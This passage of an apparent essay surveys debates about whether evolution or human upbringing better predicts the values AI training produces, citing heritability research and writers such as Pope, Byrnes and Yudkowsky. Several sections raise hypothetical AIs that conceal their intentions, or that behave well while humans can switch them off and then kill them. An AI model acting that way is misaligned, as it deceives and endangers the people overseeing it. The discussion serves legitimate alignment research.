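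Belrose's position is consistent because, like Pope, she separates the relation between fitness and values from the relation between rewards and values, and the first can be weak while the second is strong. But natural selection favored human rewards for their effect on fitness, and developers also choose rewards for the sake of a further result. A pessimist can therefore accept that rewards reliably produce certain motives and still doubt that developers will choose rewards that produce the motives they want.

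Belrose answers that the motives are easy to predict because they will be the obvious ones, those an anthropologist or psychologist would say the AI seems to display during training. *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, a post on an online forum, warns against this inference. People understand children through a theory of children's minds that comes from evolution, culture and experience of raising them. If they apply the same theory to an AI, they may take well-behaved replies as proof of good character. The AI might instead have learned to conceal things, or formed a strange idea of what counts as human or as suffering. The guess was much safer for the anthropologist in Belrose's example, who was a human looking at other humans.

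### Inborn drives and parental influence

Byrnes thinks step 2, in which most children turn out well, combines two stories. In one, inborn drives make people want, at least to some extent, to get along with others, fit into their culture and imitate role models. In the other, parents and society gradually shape children into kind and productive adults by rewarding and punishing them and controlling their experiences.

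He leans strongly towards inborn drives as the explanation. The claim that parents use crude tools to shape children into kind adults sounds to him almost as absurd as the claim that they use crude tools to shape children into adults with four-chambered hearts. He accepts that parents can ruin a child through malnutrition, isolation or lead poisoning, but he credits evolution with the ordinary good result.

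This objection matters because the argument from parents' crude tools only works if those tools produced the success. If inborn drives were mostly responsible, an AI without those drives might be much harder to shape than a child. Another critic of the essay gave the example of an alien child born thinking that sorting pebbles is the highest good. Human parents could use rewards to teach this child their language, but they would have much less success getting it to stop caring about pebbles.

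An untrained network also differs from the alien child because its parameters start at random values, so it has no love of pebbles to overcome. By the time developers begin to reward its answers, it has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, which gives it a detailed picture of how decent people behave. Marks mentioned one possible counterpart to the love of pebbles, a tendency left over from this stage to produce whatever text would plausibly come next. Developers have an easier job than someone raising the alien child, who has stubborn alien drives, but a harder one than human parents, whose children have inborn sympathy.

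Belrose's reply to Byrnes did not address the two stories, but her comparison with reward circuitry suggests an answer. If inborn rewards explain why children turn out well, that supports her claim that rewards applied directly to a learner are powerful. Children's success would then be evidence for the kind of tool developers use, and the parents' contribution would hardly matter.

Byrnes also objected to that, because the reward model in a language model's training learns from the judgments of adults and so at best captures adult preferences, which are different from inborn drives. He guessed that the inborn drive for laughter involves certain hormone levels and poorly understood signals in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. That drive has very little in common with the adult sense of humour that grows out of it over many years. If the reward model captures adult preferences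 well, he wrote, optimists should argue for that directly and leave out inborn drives.

He also asked why the simplicity of inborn drives should be encouraging when nobody knows what they are. He guesses that describing the drives behind compassion would take only hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Sotala's reason for encouragement was that simple drives should take less theory and less trial and error to reproduce in a system that researchers can inspect and experiment on. Seth Herd doubted that reproducing them would be enough. He considered sociopaths who had normal upbringings good evidence that inborn drives matter. But those drives evolved to work in a child growing up among people, and he thought they were unlikely to produce the same result in a very different kind of training.

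The environment children grow up in may be hard to reproduce for an AI. Marks guessed that people come to value cooperation with humans partly because they grow up having to deal with many humans of similar ability. An AI that mostly dealt with other AIs might come to care about AIs by the same process.

Pope and Belrose also argue that values can't be very complicated, because nearly everyone in a society understands its values and children learn them within a few years. Soares replied that an AI will obviously be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope said this missed the point, which was that human values are easy for a learner to connect to its decisions, so an AI would become aligned well before it could destroy civilization. Children are weak evidence for that claim. If a child's inborn drives already make her care what her family thinks, she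 will quickly connect their values to her own decisions. An AI might understand the same values just as easily but have no such reason to act on them.

### What twin and adoption studies measure

Research on twins and adopted children offers a way to check how much parents contribute. It mostly reports *heritability*, which Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, define as the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a population, that goes with genetic variation:

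heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance in the trait

Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. A simple estimate doubles the difference between the two correlations:

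heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If a measure of friendliness has a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25), or 50%. That accounts for all the resemblance between the identical twins, so their shared home adds nothing measurable. The other 50% comes from whatever makes identical twins raised together differ, including measurement error. If the correlations were 0.6 and 0.4, heritability would be 40% and the shared home would account for another 20%.

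In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined nearly all the twin studies of the previous fifty years, covering 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications and more than 14 million pairs of twins, with some pairs counted more than once. Average heritability was 49%. For 69% of the traits, the results fitted a simple model in which twins resemble each other only because of their genes. The traits studied include physical, medical and psychological ones, so 49% is not an estimate for kindness or honesty. But the general pattern counts against the view that differences in parenting explain most differences between adults.

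Parents seem to have more influence over social attitudes. In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were about 30 years old. Adoptive parents share no genes with their children through descent, so a resemblance between them is a sign of upbringing. For most of the seven political attitudes measured, the researchers found that parents had influenced their children both through genes and in other ways. Upbringing had the most influence on general political orientation and views about equality, while genes had the most influence on religiousness and social liberalism.

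None of these figures measures how much upbringing matters in total, because heritability concerns only differences within the population studied. If every child in a town got the same excellent reading lessons, the remaining differences in reading ability might be largely genetic, and heritability would be high. Yet without the lessons, hardly anyone there could read. Similarly, if every family teaches its children not to hit people, twin studies can't detect the effect of that teaching.

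The same limitation applies to inborn drives. Practically everyone has a heart with four chambers, so there is no variation in that trait for genes to explain, even though genes build the heart. A capacity for sympathy that all humans shared wouldn't show up in heritability estimates either. High heritability for friendliness therefore doesn't directly show that Byrnes is right about why most people are prosocial. The twin studies show only that, for many traits, differences between ordinary homes have little lasting effect.

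That is enough to weaken step 2. Belrose and Pope point to the success of rewards, punishments and role models, but ordinary families vary a great deal in how much they use these and in what style, apparently with modest effects on adult personality. Their argument would be easier to defend if it credited human culture as a whole, which twin studies hardly test, or reward circuitry. Step 3 is unaffected, because developers can vary a network's training far more than families vary in how they raise children, and the twin studies don't suggest that changes that large would have little effect.

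### Miller's critique of shard theory

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, used the same research against shard theory in *The heritability of human values*. Psychologists have found that a very wide range of traits are heritable, and he thought shard theory had to account for this. He also stressed that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. If people build up their values from experience, one might expect heritability to fall as they accumulate more of it.

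Miller did not think the small number of genes was a good defence of shard theory. He answered that nobody thinks genes specify every connection in the brain, just as nobody thinks they specify the position of every cell in the heart. He also asked when nervous systems were supposed to have become general learning machines, given that their basic layout is at least 500 million years old. A defender of learning replied that there was no such moment, and that learning gradually becomes more important as brains get larger and lives get longer.

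Byrnes finds twin studies compelling, and he had also written an essay on learning in the brain that he thought the shard theorists had drawn on. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says he firmly accepts two claims: that personality is largely independent of parenting within the normal range, and that people acquire their goals through reinforcement during life. These claims are compatible if, as Pope also suggested, genes affect what people find rewarding. Two sisters in the same home can learn opposite things from the same piano lessons because one enjoys performing and the other finds it terrifying.

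Genes can have even more indirect effects. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined someone whose genes make him small and weak. Large, aggressive people are more dangerous to him, so he learns from experience to be more fearful. His fearfulness would be heritable, even though no gene specifies it and all of it is learned.

This also suggests why heritability might rise with age. Parents choose much of a young child's world, but adults choose their own friends, work and hobbies, and have had decades to discover what suits them. Another commenter thought this kind of learning could take more than a lifetime to finish, and that early experience might permanently fix some things, such as language and a sense of identity.

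Miller's evidence therefore counts against a version of shard theory in which the environment explains most differences in values, but not against the claim that people learn their values through reward. If the reconciliation is right, how well a child turns out depends less on the parents and more on the child's reward circuitry. The choice of rewards would then matter even more for AI developers.

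### From raising an AI to being cared for by one

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made an unusual version of the family comparison, with AI as the parent and humanity as the child. He suggested that developers should try to give AIs something like maternal instincts. The only case he could think of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it was a mother with her baby.

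Hinton's proposal avoids a weakness of the argument from crude tools. Belrose and Pope start from people who behave well among others of roughly equal power, whereas a mother has almost complete power over her baby and usually looks after it anyway. But the example depends even more on inborn drives, because a baby's crying works only if its mother is already disposed to care. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such a disposition into a machine. Byrnes hopes to find a way by studying human social drives, but he writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that finding code that would produce good prosocial motivations is still an unsolved problem.

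## Why pessimists keep evolution and discount human upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that loving parents usually raise decent children, but they think the result depends on what a human baby inherits, and that an AI inherits nothing of the kind. They see natural selection as a closer precedent because it had no human nature to build on. It kept whatever worked and eventually produced general intelligence.

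### Evolution in *AGI Ruin*

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue against the hope that training hard enough on exactly the right loss will produce a mind that wants the right thing. Natural selection applied a simple, exact criterion, genetic fitness, for a very long time, yet people don't explicitly pursue fitness. He sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same from AI. A search with limited resources settles on the first solutions that score well, and he expects these to be minds that don't want what they were selected for.

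He also expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals. A hunter who wrongly believes that a river is shallow soon finds out, because the river has one real depth and he has to wade through it. Nothing corrects a goal in the same way. Natural selection would equally favour a hunter who wanted sex and one who wanted descendants, as long as they left equally many children, but the two would behave very differently once contraception existed. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers could get people to the Moon. He thinks that wanting the right thing has no such core for a search to find.

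Turner disputes that goals are especially likely not to carry over. Suppose developers want an AI that values bananas, and it later fills the world with every kind of fruit. In Turner's view, the AI valued fruit all along, and the mistake was in the training that gave it that value. An AI that really did value bananas would try to keep that value as its abilities grew, because losing it would mean fewer bananas. Turner considers this argument reasonably strong but not airtight. Developers would also still face the problem that worries Yudkowsky, since an AI that loves bananas and an AI that loves fruit may behave identically throughout training.

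Yudkowsky also draws a lesson from how late human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness. He places the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and says people's behaviour still served fitness then. When contraception, fast-changing culture and a habit of self-reflection later arrived almost together, many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness broke down at once. He expects AI developers to face a similar problem, in which a jump in ability breaks several safeguards at once.

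Yudkowsky and Soares kept the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' summary, the chapter uses evolution to warn anyone who expects to get friendly AIs by repeatedly selecting the ones that respond in a friendly way. The book also compares a network's parameters with DNA. It is hard to predict someone's behaviour from their genome, and engineers know even less about how a network's parameters relate to what it does.

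According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter covers the objection that training should remove wrong desires because they should be a disadvantage. The desire for sex suggests how a wrong desire could survive, since it was not a disadvantage before reliable contraception.

### An existence proof, an illustration and a forecast

People use the evolution analogy to support claims of very different strength. The most modest is that selecting for X need not produce a mind that wants X. This needs only an existence proof, so one clear case is enough, however much natural selection differs from gradient descent. The only way to rebut it is to deny that humans are such a case.

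The existence proof is also of limited use, because few optimists believe the rule it refutes. In *The Standard Analogy*, Davis's pessimist claims to have disproved the idea that training on a reward always produces a mind that pursues the reward. His opponent agrees that the idea is dumb. She thinks that whether developers get what they train for depends on the goal and how they train for it. Humans are not a counterexample to a rule about training neural networks on carefully chosen data, because nobody trained them that way.

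The evolution analogy can also be used as an illustration, to help people notice features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals. A commenter who defended Soares against Pope thought Soares mostly meant it this way. Once people have noticed those features, the commenter wrote, they can forget about evolution and think directly about AI. Pope answered that a lesson from evolution carries over to AI training only if the two processes share the mechanism behind it, and that calling both "optimization" doesn't show that they do. The commenter replied that the argument never relied on putting them in the same class.

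Differences between evolution and AI training do little harm when evolution is used only as an illustration, but the illustration also adds no evidence. The case for worry has to come from what people then find in AI training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects even to this use, arguing that an inaccurate comparison makes people wrongly think they understand how AI works.

The strongest claim is a forecast that AIs trained by methods like today's will want something other than what their developers intended. *AGI Ruin* makes this forecast and also gives an existence proof. Yudkowsky says the human case is enough to defeat plans that assume training on a simple concept produces a mind devoted to it. His prediction that the same thing will happen with AI also rests on theoretical reasons.

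Any difference that affects how goals form matters to the forecast. Davis's optimist stresses how little guidance natural selection gave. It favoured whatever left more descendants, regardless of the motives involved, whereas developers can give a network feedback on billions of examples. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that natural selection had to specify goals through the genome, which is like trying to give an AI its goals by choosing only the network's design and training settings, something no developer attempts.

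Davis's characters also argue about animal breeding, which is selection with a purpose. The optimist says that breeders succeeded in producing loyal dogs and meaty livestock. She expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would stay roughly loyal even after they became cleverer than people. The pessimist answers that experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less, and that farmers who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist thinks a breeder who had considered carefully what the selection rewarded could have foreseen these results.

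The pessimist's last argument concerns precision. Suppose that a future people could survive requires developers to specify 100 bits of information about an AI's goals. A random guess would then succeed with probability

1 ÷ 2^100 ≈ 1 ÷ 10^30

and training that supplied a few of those bits would hardly help. The optimist doubts that the target is so narrow. Evolution can't settle this, because it doesn't reveal how much of what people care about would survive an AI with roughly the right values. A forecast of disaster therefore needs a premise about the size of the target that has to come from somewhere else.

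The evolution analogy also has to be weighed against direct evidence about AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, which is a sensible starting point for predicting the next war but a silly way to estimate casualties in one already being fought. It argues that evolution might have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, before researchers could study trained systems. Yudkowsky would object to the comparison with a war in progress. He thinks many problems will appear only in systems powerful enough to be dangerous, and researchers can't safely collect evidence about those. How much weight evolution deserves in a forecast depends heavily on whether he is right.

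### Replies to Pope from Mowshowitz and Soares

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to Pope's claim that evolution provides *no* evidence for a sharp left turn. He imagined a different history, in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress to develop and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. That history would surely have made people less worried about AI. If so, the actual history should make them at least slightly more worried, because a consistent estimate is an average of the estimates someone would hold after each possible result:

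P(H) = P(H | divergence) × P(divergence) + P(H | no divergence) × P(no divergence)

H is the hypothesis that AIs will diverge badly from their developers' goals. Suppose a woman who knows nothing of human history gives H a probability of 30%. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that humans diverged from fitness, and would lower her estimate of H to 12% if she learned that they hadn't. When she learns that they did, her estimate should rise to 32%.

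A commenter defending Pope accepted that the imaginary history would have greatly strengthened the optimists' case, but denied that the real one supports the pessimists. Those claims are strictly inconsistent, but the commenter also thought evolution's failure was unsurprising because evolution is much weaker than gradient descent at shaping minds. As the example shows, an unsurprising result may barely change an estimate. So Mowshowitz is right that the real history is some evidence for the pessimists, though Pope could still be right that it is very little.

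Mowshowitz also replied to Pope's story about the company that fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. He wrote that if a dominant manufacturer did this, it would be valuable information about whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers. That is true of companies, but the company in the story stood for natural selection, which has no engineers who could have known better.

Mowshowitz has a stronger reply to the idea that every human brain is a separate training run. If so, what a person comes to want depends heavily on the data and conditions of their training. AI developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques, so he asked why the idea should reassure anyone. Pope's defender answered that a series of different systems doesn't count as goal misgeneralization. That is a fair point about the term, but Mowshowitz's worry applies to each new system whatever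 people call the failure.

Finally, Mowshowitz doubted that sudden growth in ability required anything like human culture. Many fast copies of an AI that could do a human researcher's work might speed up AI research enormously. He noted that each major stage of history has been shorter than the last, with agriculture lasting millennia, industry centuries and the information age decades, so another leap within a few years would fit the pattern. Pope's defender replied that this would repeat the human case only if the AI's own learning also outpaced the training that corrects it, and that faster research might improve the training as well as the learning.

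Pope points out that early humans had no concept of fitness, but Soares's example of birth control concerns people who do. Soares wrote that once humans could reason about fitness, they predictably did not begin to eat and have sex for its sake, and instead "they invent condoms" (quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, 2023).

Pope's theory would predict the same, since people had already learned to value other things and nothing rewarded them for thinking about fitness. The human case isn't evidence about what happens to a learner, such as a language model, that already has the relevant concept when its rewards begin.

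### Whether humans count as a failure of evolution

All of these arguments assume that natural selection failed to give humans the right goal. Cannell thinks it succeeded spectacularly. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and he gives humans a score of more than 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. It doesn't matter to him that people rarely think about fitness, since a species that consciously pursued only fitness might have left fewer descendants. He adds that some people, such as old noble families obsessed with their bloodlines, come close to pursuing it.

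Cannell also argues that if intelligence regularly turned species against reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of clever dinosaurs or elephants that stopped breeding. He concedes that people could not discuss the question if their ancestors had died out this way, so human survival alone proves little. The missing ruins don't prove much either, because there may be none simply because no other species became intelligent enough to build anything.

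His critics answered that natural selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common *relative to* their rivals. A commenter called TekhneMakre imagined a gene, A, that helps its carriers to reproduce slightly more than others but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. In numbers, suppose that carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, and that when everyone has the gene it cuts everybody's offspring by 10%. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5% per generation:

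ratio after n generations = starting ratio × 1.05^n

If 1% of the species has the gene at first, about 57% will have it after 100 generations. Once every member has it, a species whose numbers would otherwise hold steady shrinks by 5.5% each generation, since 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945. A gene with the opposite effects would die out even though it would help the whole species.

Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and whole species, so a gene that ruins its population eventually disappears with it. TekhneMakre thought selection within a species was far stronger. Cannell also insisted that the exact measure of success didn't matter because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. But a critic accused him of looking at an extreme result and declaring afterwards that natural selection had been searching for it all along, a method by which no result could count as a failure.

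People do badly if measured by relative frequency. One commenter observed that people with the most control over how many children they have tend to choose fewer. Others expected natural selection to correct this as groups with large families, such as the Amish, gradually replace the rest. That would take many generations, and culture changes much faster, so the correction may never catch up.

Yudkowsky's own standard makes Cannell's argument harder to dismiss. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would consider alignment solved if anybody at all survived. By an equally low standard, natural selection has succeeded so far. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* says that parental love already tracks fitness less closely than it did among hunter-gatherers, and that the connection would break entirely if people could move their minds into computers, since nobody would bother to keep their DNA. Cannell's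 reply to arguments of this kind is that a prediction of human extinction cannot serve as evidence in an argument for doom. So far, parental love has drifted away from what selection favoured, but without the total loss that pessimists fear from AI.

Kaj Sotala doubts that natural selection had a single goal that humans could have failed to adopt. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target. Moths become darker or paler depending on which colour survives better where they live. Selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, and later favour bacteria that make neither. On this view, nothing consistently pushed the human mind towards wanting fitness.

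One defender of the analogy replied that the preferred shade of moth isn't arbitrary. Moths change colour because the change helps them survive and reproduce, so reproduction is a better candidate for the objective than any shade. He compared this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Tactics that beat early versions stopped working later, but AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning. Sotala answered that AlphaGo could aim directly at winning from the start, and its training pushed it that way throughout. Humans acquired many motives, some closely tied to reproduction, like wanting children, and others much less so, like wanting to make art.

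Sotala accepts that an AI's behaviour may drift from its original purpose when conditions change. He rejects the stronger claim that it will become unrecognizable, partly because most people still want children. He also suspects that the evolution analogy involves a bait-and-switch. Pessimists infer from human evolution that AIs will miss their goals, but early humans lacked the intelligence to pursue fitness explicitly, whereas developers could train an AI on an explicit goal from the beginning.

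The defender thought that the weaker claim was worrying enough, because an old motive can suddenly lead to very different actions. For almost all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death as their ancestors eradicated smallpox. Similarly, an AI that really wanted to make tiny metal squiggles might please people for as long as they could switch it off, and kill them once they couldn't. The smallpox example shows that behaviour can change abruptly while motives stay the same. But those motives led to something good, so the example gives no reason to expect that such changes will usually be bad.

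*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the premise that humans are misaligned with evolution. The word "gene" can mean a unit of heredity, as in Gregor Mendel's work on peas, or a particular stretch of DNA. According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats the stretch of DNA as what natural selection favours. But if selection favoured DNA as such, animals would probably carry spare copies of their genome in every cell, since copies take almost no resources to make. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard the nucleus that holds their DNA. Selection favours traits, regardless of what carries them. The essay concludes that most people are partly aligned with evolution, because they want the future to contain people much like themselves.

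This weakens the example of minds that move into computers. They would lose their DNA but could keep many human traits, so it is unclear whether natural selection would have failed. But it doesn't show that people want what selection favoured. Someone can hope that humanity flourishes without wanting their own traits to displace their neighbours'. A commenter who liked the point about traits added that humans produce far more babies than chance would predict, but far fewer than they could. The commenter would probably call an AI misaligned if it had the same relationship to its training signal.

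### Kindness as an inherited response

Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) explains why he gives so little weight to upbringing. The title comes from a science-fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries a lever off the alien bridge and carries it to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about children, because they see parents being kind or strict but never see the inherited machinery in the child that responds to it.

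Yudkowsky compares the inherited machinery for absorbing a culture with the machinery for growing fur. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one with thick fur all year, because it also has to detect and respond to the cold. Yet someone who watches the fur appear may give all the credit to the weather. Similarly, children may return kindness for kindness because natural selection built that response into them. Yudkowsky suggests trying to raise a fish as a Mormon to see how much inherited machinery is needed.

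Inherited machinery also affects what children learn. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of half-formed languages develop a creole, with a proper grammar that the adults' speech lacked. But when the Soviet Union tried to produce selfless workers through schools and posters, it failed. Yudkowsky concludes that no known childhood produces selfless people, because humans did not inherit a tendency to respond that way.

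Yudkowsky argues that a machine that wants only to make paperclips will still want only that after loving parents raise it. Programmers could try to build in a human child's responses to upbringing, he says, but unconditional niceness would be simpler, and anyone who can't build that can't build niceness that depends on a good upbringing. When the economist Robin Hanson asked him to agree that a grown AI would still depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky said it would, in whatever way its designers had made it depend.

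The essay describes programmers writing an AI's responses line by line, which nobody does with a modern network. The paperclip machine and the alien child who loves sorting pebbles also have fixed goals before their upbringing starts, while an untrained network has none. Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* fits modern systems better. He says words expose only the surface of human thought, so a system that imitates them need not work like a person underneath. He expects the inside of a language model to be very alien. If he is right, kind training might still affect such a system, but we could not assume it would have the same effect as on a child.

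### Good behaviour and equal power

People tend to treat one another well partly because none of them is much stronger than the rest. Critics raised this point against Turner, and it gives pessimists another reason to discount childhood. One of these critics added a case closer to the one that worries pessimists, in which a man has had all the power in the world since birth and has learned that he can end any conflict by destroying his opponents. The critic would not expect him to care much about others. Another commenter suspected that human values look stable only because people have limited abilities, and that those values would change greatly if people could freely modify their own minds.

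A vegan replied that some people do care about creatures far weaker than themselves, and that researchers should find out how this happens. The vegan also pointed out that developers need to make only one artificial mind kind to the weak, not a whole civilization, and could model it on the kindest people. The existence of vegans shows that power over animals doesn't always destroy concern for them. But vegans grew up among people who could stop them from doing as they liked, so we can't tell from them how someone whom nobody could ever stop would treat the weak.

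### The charge that researchers stop at "messy"

Turner and Pope think that alignment researchers dismiss humans far too quickly. In the discussion of his essay on humans as evidence, Turner complained that researchers tend to stop at the thought that humans are "hacky kludges", and asked how they know this. He admitted that as late as 2021 he, too, had considered humans hopelessly messy and wanted an AI with a cleaner design.

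In the essay, Turner imagines an alien who has built computers out of protein, some of which ended up with human values. Many researchers would drop their other work to learn how the alien did it. Turner says that people are such computers. He acknowledges that the alien, unlike natural selection, succeeded on purpose, but thinks the result is equally worth studying either way.

Turner also objects when people explain human empathy by saying that evolution selected for it, because that may explain why the mechanism exists but not how it works. When a commenter called it hopelessly naive to rely on empathy because AIs won't face the same evolutionary pressures, Turner replied that the same reasoning would rule out aeroplanes, which never evolved under pressure to fly. Another participant added that researchers can study the learning process that produces empathy without repeating the evolution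 that led to it.

Turner makes a similar complaint about *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky calls evolution the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence with goals of its own. Turner counts every person as another case, because each person's reward circuitry trained a brain that came to value things other than reward. He also criticizes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for calling reinforcement learning unpromising, because Turner considers reinforcement learning the only method known to have produced human-compatible values.

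Some of Turner's critics gave reasons beyond "messy". The one who raised the point about power said that many people had thought about the mechanisms behind human kindness and concluded that they wouldn't scale. Another suggested that human values depend on many inborn rewards that evolution had tuned to balance one another, which would make them hard to copy. A third compared Turner's essay to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but doesn't help anyone who doesn't know how to extract it. A defender replied that people had worked hard on extracting nuclear energy, while hardly anyone had seriously tried to learn from how human values form. After a discussion with the researcher bmk, Turner added a note conceding there could be valid reasons to study idealized agents, but he still thought researchers had turned to them without enough evidence.

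Pessimists do use facts about human learning when these support worry. Yudkowsky cites the children who speak creoles and the failure of Soviet indoctrination to argue against raising an AI like a child. This is consistent with his view of childhood, since both examples suggest that the result of an upbringing depends on inherited machinery. The example of the man with absolute power doesn't require AIs to resemble people if it is only a reason not to count on ordinary people's good behaviour. But anyone who uses it to predict that a powerful AI will turn cruel is treating a human life as a precedent for AI.

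## Why Steven Byrnes accepts the human learning analogy and remains worried

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that people learn their values within a lifetime, and that this learning is a better model for AI than evolution. But he still expects future AIs to be ruthless unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough. These views are consistent, because someone can believe that rewards shape values and still fear that developers will choose the wrong rewards.

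Byrnes is also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes this to their disagreements about the evolution analogy, what sort of preferences a powerful AI would have, and how narrow the target is.

### How people will build AGI

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes rejects a common comparison between evolution and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can master new subjects and solve new problems as people can. He starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, keeps editing an inner algorithm, which chooses moves based on what is on the screen. The analogy he rejects treats evolution as an outer algorithm that found the human brain, and concludes that gradient descent will one day find an inner algorithm that is an AGI.

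Byrnes argues that AGI will not meet all of three conditions at once:

- People run an automated outer search that finds an inner algorithm.
- The search does the real design work, so the programmers have no idea why the result learns anything.
- The inner algorithm is the whole AGI and works without the outer one, as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for descendants to evolve.

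Byrnes readily accepts that AGI will meet two of them. For instance, programmers might design a learning algorithm themselves and use an automated search only to tune its settings.

Byrnes first argues from history. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding flying machines over many generations, and people invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He thinks this is because automated search suits algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write by hand. A program that recognizes trucks can run thousands of times a second, and nobody could write down everything about how trucks look. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer, but it works by a few simple principles that people can figure out.

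One commenter objected that automated searches had already discovered learning algorithms, including temporal-difference learning. Byrnes calculated that the search that found it had contributed at most 104 bits of information, about as much as 13 characters of text, to thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers already knew that the method worked and had made sure their search could find it.

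Byrnes also expects a search to produce slow programs. A network that can only multiply matrices could sort lists using multiplications, but ordinary sorting code would run far faster. He guesses that this kind of inefficiency could slow an AGI down by orders of magnitude. Another commenter expected a slowdown of far less than tenfold for almost any algorithm that people care about. Neither had measurements, so this argument is weaker than the historical one.

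Byrnes did not mean his argument to be reassuring. He wrote that he had no idea which way of building AGI would be safer, and told a commenter that he was drafting an article on "why we're doomed". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that people use the evolution analogy for two purposes. He thought it was a poor guide to how people will build AGI but a good guide to how a trained system could end up with the wrong goals. Byrnes confirmed that his essay was only about the process of building AGI.

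### Three ways to match the roles

Byrnes proposed a different comparison, "genome = code". In it, the human genome corresponds to the code that programmers write to train an AI, so programmers take evolution's place. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained AI.

People who compare evolution with AI can therefore match the roles in at least three ways:

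| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a human lifetime | What to expect of an AI's goals | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | What the trained model does and learns after training | They only correlate with the training signal, and may later diverge from it | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| The research field, which tries out architectures and keeps those that work | A training run | They depend on the run's rewards and data, and evolution reveals little about them | Pope, in effect |
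| The programmer who writes the reward function | A training run | They resemble the rewards, but may surprise the programmer who chose them | Byrnes |

If gradient descent is analogous to evolution, then a trained model is analogous to a human. People are indifferent to genetic fitness, so the analogy directly implies that the model may not pursue what its training rewarded.

The evolution analogy mostly stops being a warning if the research field plays the part of evolution. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that better code outcompetes other code over thousands of days, in the market and for academic prestige, much as organisms with better genes outcompete others over millions of generations. People don't want to maximize their fitness, so by analogy a chatbot won't want its architecture to win market share, but no developer was hoping it would. To learn whether the chatbot will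 want what its own training rewarded, we would have to look at how rewards shape people during their lives. Pope argues similarly that evolution affected human values only through the learning process and rewards that it built.

Byrnes agrees that tuning an AGI's settings would resemble evolution, but he expects people to do most of the design. The programmer who writes the reward function would then matter most, so a warning drawn from evolution applies again.

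### A designer on the savannah

Byrnes explains the warning with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns, and must decide what it should find rewarding. She makes injuries painful so that people avoid them, and makes sweet food pleasant because it is nourishing. She tests the design, adjusts it, and then leaves people to live on their own.

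Modern humans learned their values from the rewards Ev designed, yet she would find them strange. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. They explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house, and they drink cola because she gave them a taste for sweet food. When they dislike a drive she gave them, they change it, taking Ozempic to reduce hunger or Adderall to improve attention.

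This story is compatible with everything Pope says about the girl who grows up loving dogs. Pope's argument that rewards screen off evolution applies when someone already knows the rewards. But a programmer has to choose the rewards, and wants to know how well they will serve their intended purpose once the learner understands far more than it did at first. The human case bears on that question even if all adults' values closely resemble what they found rewarding as children.

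Still, the story is weaker evidence than a real engineering failure would be. Byrnes attributes the results of natural selection, which has no foresight, to Ev, a designer who has some. He admits that with hindsight we could say Ev should have seen these things coming. Programmers have that hindsight, since they know about junk food and video games. Ev also never corrects her design after releasing it, whereas Belrose expects developers to keep adjusting their AIs. Byrnes assumes that AGIs will eventually invent new technologies without detailed human approval, which would make Ev's position a fair comparison. Even then, the story gives a reason to expect surprises, which may not be disastrous.

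### Approval Reward

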